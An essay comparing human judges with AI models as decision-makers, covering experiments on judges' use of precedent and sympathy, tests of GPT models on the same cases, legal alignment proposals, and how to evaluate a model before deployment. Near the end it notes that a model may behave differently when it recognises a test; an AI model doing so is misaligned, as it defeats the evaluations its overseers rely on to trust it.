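A judge can still change after her appointment. From 1976 to 1998, the legal scholar Henry Manne's institute invited every federal judge to a two-week economics course, paid for a beachside hotel and welcomed their families. Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson were among the lecturers. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that the teaching was "far more intense than the Florida sun". By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended, and nobody could penalise a judge for ignoring what the course taught.

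Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, measured how the course affected judges' decisions. They left out judges who never attended, because those judges differed from those who did. They compared how each judge's decisions changed after the course with the change among colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. For much of the period the course was full and places went to whoever applied first, so the year a judge attended was partly luck. Cases were assigned randomly, so judges on the same court should also have heard similar cases.

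After the course, appeal judges voted against federal labour and environmental agencies 16 to 17 percentage points more often. Trial judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted person to prison, and their sentences grew almost 20 per cent longer. Judges also used more economic language in their opinions, although that effect faded.

The change in sentencing is surprising because the course paid little attention to criminal law. Economists of the time argued that severe penalties could make up for a low chance of catching offenders, and judges may have drawn their own conclusions from this. Prison sentences rose by 8 points for crimes other than drug offences. The rise for drug offences was about half that and not statistically significant. According to a former director of the course, Friedman always began his lectures with the legalisation of recreational drugs.

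The evidence on regulation is less secure. In three of the four main versions of the analysis, judges had begun turning against the agencies before they attended the course, so some may have signed up because their views were already shifting. Other versions don't show that earlier trend, but Ash and colleagues cannot rule out this explanation. They can also measure the effect only for the first few years after the course, because the comparison judges eventually took it too.

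Fear and ambition do not easily explain these changes. Judges who only applied the law, or only voted with their party, would not have changed. The lecturers apparently persuaded the judges. This is close to learning, except that nobody had shown them a mistake. Whether their decisions improved depends on one's view of longer prison sentences.

Businesses and conservative foundations paid for much of the course. Manne recalled that he asked eleven large corporations for $10,000 each, in letters that discussed antitrust law at length, and that all eleven paid. Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on antitrust cases, but they had only about 100 of them. The rules that protect judges from punishment do little to stop corporations from influencing judges by funding their education. An AI system is far more exposed to influence through its training, because its developer chooses almost everything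 it learns from.

### The same cases for judges and models

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, asked 31 US federal judges to decide an appeal based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an army that attacked civilians, and the question was whether he was guilty of aiding the army's crimes if nobody had proved that he aimed his help specifically at those crimes. Some judges received a precedent that required this proof, and others received one that did not. The defendant was either a remorseful Croat who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant Serb who mocked the tribunal.

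The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 per cent. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character.

*Judges in the Lab* (Spamann 2021) reports a similar experiment with 299 judges from seven countries. Precedent again had no effect overall, and judges from common law countries, where precedent is binding, decided much as judges from civil law countries did. Judges from different countries did differ in which documents they used and how they wrote their reasons. A national legal education may therefore affect how judges justify their decisions more than what they decide. However, the Chinese judges studied by Liu and colleagues did follow a strong precedent.

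In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the war crimes case to OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 times, 25 for each combination of precedent and defendant. When the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported his conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the human judges did so about 40 per cent of the time. Overall it followed precedent and ignored sympathy, much as law students had when Spamann and Klöhn tested them.

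Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They explained that sympathy influences real judges and instructed it to take sympathy into account. It still did not favour the sympathetic man, but it stopped following the precedent. They also asked it to reason as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges weigh justice and policy as well as rules. It again upheld the conviction and added policy arguments for doing so.

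Some newer models did respond to sympathy, and at one setting Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on the sympathetic man. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o overlooked the personal details because it worked from summaries of the longest documents. That explanation does not fit their description of the experiment, in which those details appeared only in documents that GPT-4o received in full.

Because American judges do not ordinarily handle war crimes, Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and 50 minutes to decide it. A woman had been severely injured while a friend was driving, and her pain and other non-financial losses came to $750,000. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska did not, so the judges had to decide which state's law applied.

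Under Wyoming's rule, a court applies the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which a court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both friends lived. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 the same materials 200 times.

| Court | Accident | Friends' home | Correct law | Judges who applied it | GPT-5 runs that applied it |
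|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska (no cap) | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas (cap) | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

The judges followed the law in 52 per cent of cases and GPT-5 in 100 per cent. Sympathy for either friend made no clear difference to the decisions of the judges or GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, but GPT-4.1 scored 50 per cent because it chose the friends' home state every time, which was right in South Dakota and wrong in Wyoming.

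### When a judge departs from the rule

The judges chose Nebraska's law, which gave the injured woman all her money, about as often when it was the wrong answer (19 of 28) as when it was the right one (23 of 33). Posner and Saran think many of the judges may have found the cap unjust, though they caution that the sample is too small to prove it. Both Wyoming judges who avoided the cap wrote that public policy allowed an exception.

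The judges who did not apply the cap later gained support from the Kansas Supreme Court. The experiment took place in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the court struck down the state's cap as a violation of the right to a jury trial. A model that applied the cap perfectly would have been enforcing a rule that the state's highest court was about to reject. Still, a trial judge in Wyoming does not have the Kansas Supreme Court's authority over Kansas law, and a litigant who relied on the cap in 2018 was entitled to expect courts to apply it.

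Some of the judges' apparent departures from the law may have been lawful. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one correct answer, because it also directs judges to consider where the injury and the conduct that caused it took place. Counting every South Dakota decision as lawful would raise the judges' score from 32 out of 61 to 58, but that is too generous. Of the 26 South Dakota judges who gave the "wrong" answer, 14 made a plain mistake by looking at where the friends lived by the time of the trial instead of at the time of the accident. Counting those 14 as errors and the other 12 as reasonable judgment gives the judges 44 out of 61, or 72 per cent.

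GPT-5 still did better, but people disagree about whether that makes it a better judge. Posner and Saran argue in their first paper that GPT-4o cannot be better than professional judges, because it decided like law students and nobody thinks students would make better judges. That argument is weaker than it looks, because students could be better than judges at applying a precedent and much worse at running a trial or recognising a lie.

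Posner and Saran also describe a case in which judges' discretion did harm. New York law allowed judges setting bail to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee, but many also considered the seriousness of the charge. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues calculated that a statistical model of that risk could have cut the number of people jailed by 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. Yet Posner and Saran defend such disobedience as a normal part of a legal system, because it lets judges soften rules that would otherwise produce absurd or unpopular results.

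It matters whether anyone can check a judge's departure from a rule. The Wyoming judges who cited public policy gave a reason that a higher court could accept or reject, while a judge who hides her dislike of the cap behind a vague standard does not. An AI system could follow the rule strictly and refer a case to a person when the result looks unfair. That would keep departures visible, though someone would have to test whether the system refers the right cases. Posner and Saran suggest a similar arrangement in which AI decides low-stakes disputes governed by mechanical rules and human judges review the results.

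### What the experiments leave out

The judges in these experiments had less than an hour to decide, with no clerks or colleagues to consult, and their decisions affected no real person. They might have been more careful in court. GPT-5's 200 answers are also weaker evidence than they may appear. As Posner and Saran acknowledge, they are more like 200 answers from one person than answers from 200 people, and they all concern a single car accident.

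The accident case also had a correct answer, which the researchers needed to score it. Eric Alston and William Lehr, in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), identify three kinds of case that have none. In the first, the facts are ones that nobody foresaw when writing the law. In the second, everyone agrees on the facts, but the legal standard is too imprecise to settle whether they meet it. In the third, the judge has to weigh things that have no common measure. Courts of last resort hear many such cases, and a perfect score on the accident case is weak evidence of how a model would decide them.

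Judges did better in other experiments. When sitting judges and lawyers interpreted statutes on subjects that divide Americans, their answers did not follow their cultural values. The general public's answers did, and law students' answers did nearly as much. This suggests that professional norms, the standards that members of a profession learn and expect of one another, can restrain judges even when nobody threatens to punish them. These norms may work best when the profession agrees about what is improper. Lawyers widely agree that judges should not let their politics decide what a word means, but they have never agreed on how far a judge may bend a rule out of mercy.

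AI models pick up professional norms too. In Wang's audit experiment, for example, they referred a client's job offer to someone more senior. Posner and Saran suspect that models learn the official account of judging, in which judges simply apply rules, because textbooks and judges' own opinions describe it that way. If so, a model may follow a profession's stated norms more closely than its members do, and may never learn the unstated ones that experienced judges use to decide when to make an exception.

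### Training a model to judge

Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that language models resemble judges so closely that the study of each can improve the other. A judge decides a new case by finding a pattern in earlier decisions and extending it. A model extends patterns in its training data, which Caputo compares to precedent. When several extensions fit equally well, a judge chooses between them by considering justice or policy. Developers try to train models to make such choices according to human values, which is called alignment.

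Caputo matches two theories of judging with two methods of alignment. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought judges should interpret the law in light of the moral principles that best justify it. Caputo connects this with constitutional AI, in which a developer trains a model to follow a written set of principles. The law professor Cass Sunstein emphasised that judges who disagree about the underlying theory can still settle a case by comparing it with earlier ones. Some alignment researchers similarly build collections of decided examples for models to follow.

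The comparison between training data and precedent is the least convincing part. A judge must follow a binding precedent even when she thinks it is wrong, because a court with authority over her decided it. Training data has no such authority. It includes overruled cases, bad arguments and courtroom novels, and a model can pick up patterns from any of them. Training is more like a judge's education, and Manne's economics course is a warning that education can change decisions on subjects the teachers barely discussed.

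In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) describe a research programme based on similar ideas. They object that companies write most of the principles their models follow, with little public input, whereas democracies make law through open procedures that people can challenge. They would therefore design AI systems to obey the law that would bind a person doing the same work. For example, a system that markets a product would not make fraudulent claims, whether or not the law of fraud applies to the system itself.

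The programme also explores how lawyers' methods of interpretation could guide AI systems in situations that the rules do not settle, and how legal concepts could help make systems more reliable and easier to trust. Kolt and colleagues regard the law as a minimum standard, not a complete guide to good behaviour. Someone also has to decide whose law applies when the user, the server and the person affected are in three different countries, and how to apply laws that depend on intent.

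GPT-5's perfect score is encouraging for the first part of this programme, but the researchers had helped the model a great deal by finding the relevant law and writing arguments for both sides. The second part is harder to assess because it concerns cases with no known correct answer. Kolt and colleagues doubt that current systems can make the moral judgments that some theories of interpretation require.

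### Choosing a judge and choosing a model

By the time a president nominates a judge, people have usually watched her work for decades. Opposing lawyers know whether she keeps her word, and if she has already been a judge, anyone can read her opinions. Some of her decisions will have lost her money or friends. A developer may have only weeks to examine a new model, which has no such history.

A long career is good evidence about a person partly because few people can fake decency for 20 years, and partly because it takes years for enough revealing situations to arise. A tester can create those situations for a model, and can run it on more claims in a day than a judge decides in her career. If a model gets 1 per cent of 10,000 varied claims wrong, the tester knows its error rate on claims of that kind to within about 0.2 percentage points. The judges' score in the accident experiment is based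 on 61 decisions, so its margin of error is about 13 points.

The claims have to be varied, though, because GPT-4.1 would have scored 100 per cent on any number of South Dakota accidents, and only the Wyoming ones exposed its fixed habit. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, without the effort a person would need to keep up a pretence for 20 years. A month of ordinary work could therefore be better evidence than ten thousand tests it can recognise.

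Courts also spread the risk of a bad appointment across many judges, chosen by different people at different times. If one judge is too harsh, most litigants will still appear before someone else. Posner and Saran value this variety and doubt that AI can reproduce it. If an agency relies on one model for every claim and that model is too harsh, every claimant is exposed to it.

The operator can at least undo that appointment quickly, but a model can make many errors in a short time. The poor tribunal judge made 600 extra wrong decisions in 20 years. A model with the same error rate that decides 10,000 claims a month would make 1,000 extra wrong decisions even if its operator withdrew it after one month. Unlike people who appoint judges for life, the operator can first give the new model 2 per cent of the claims for a month and have reviewers check every decision. A bad choice would then produce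 20 extra errors, which the reviewers could correct before anyone loses a benefit.
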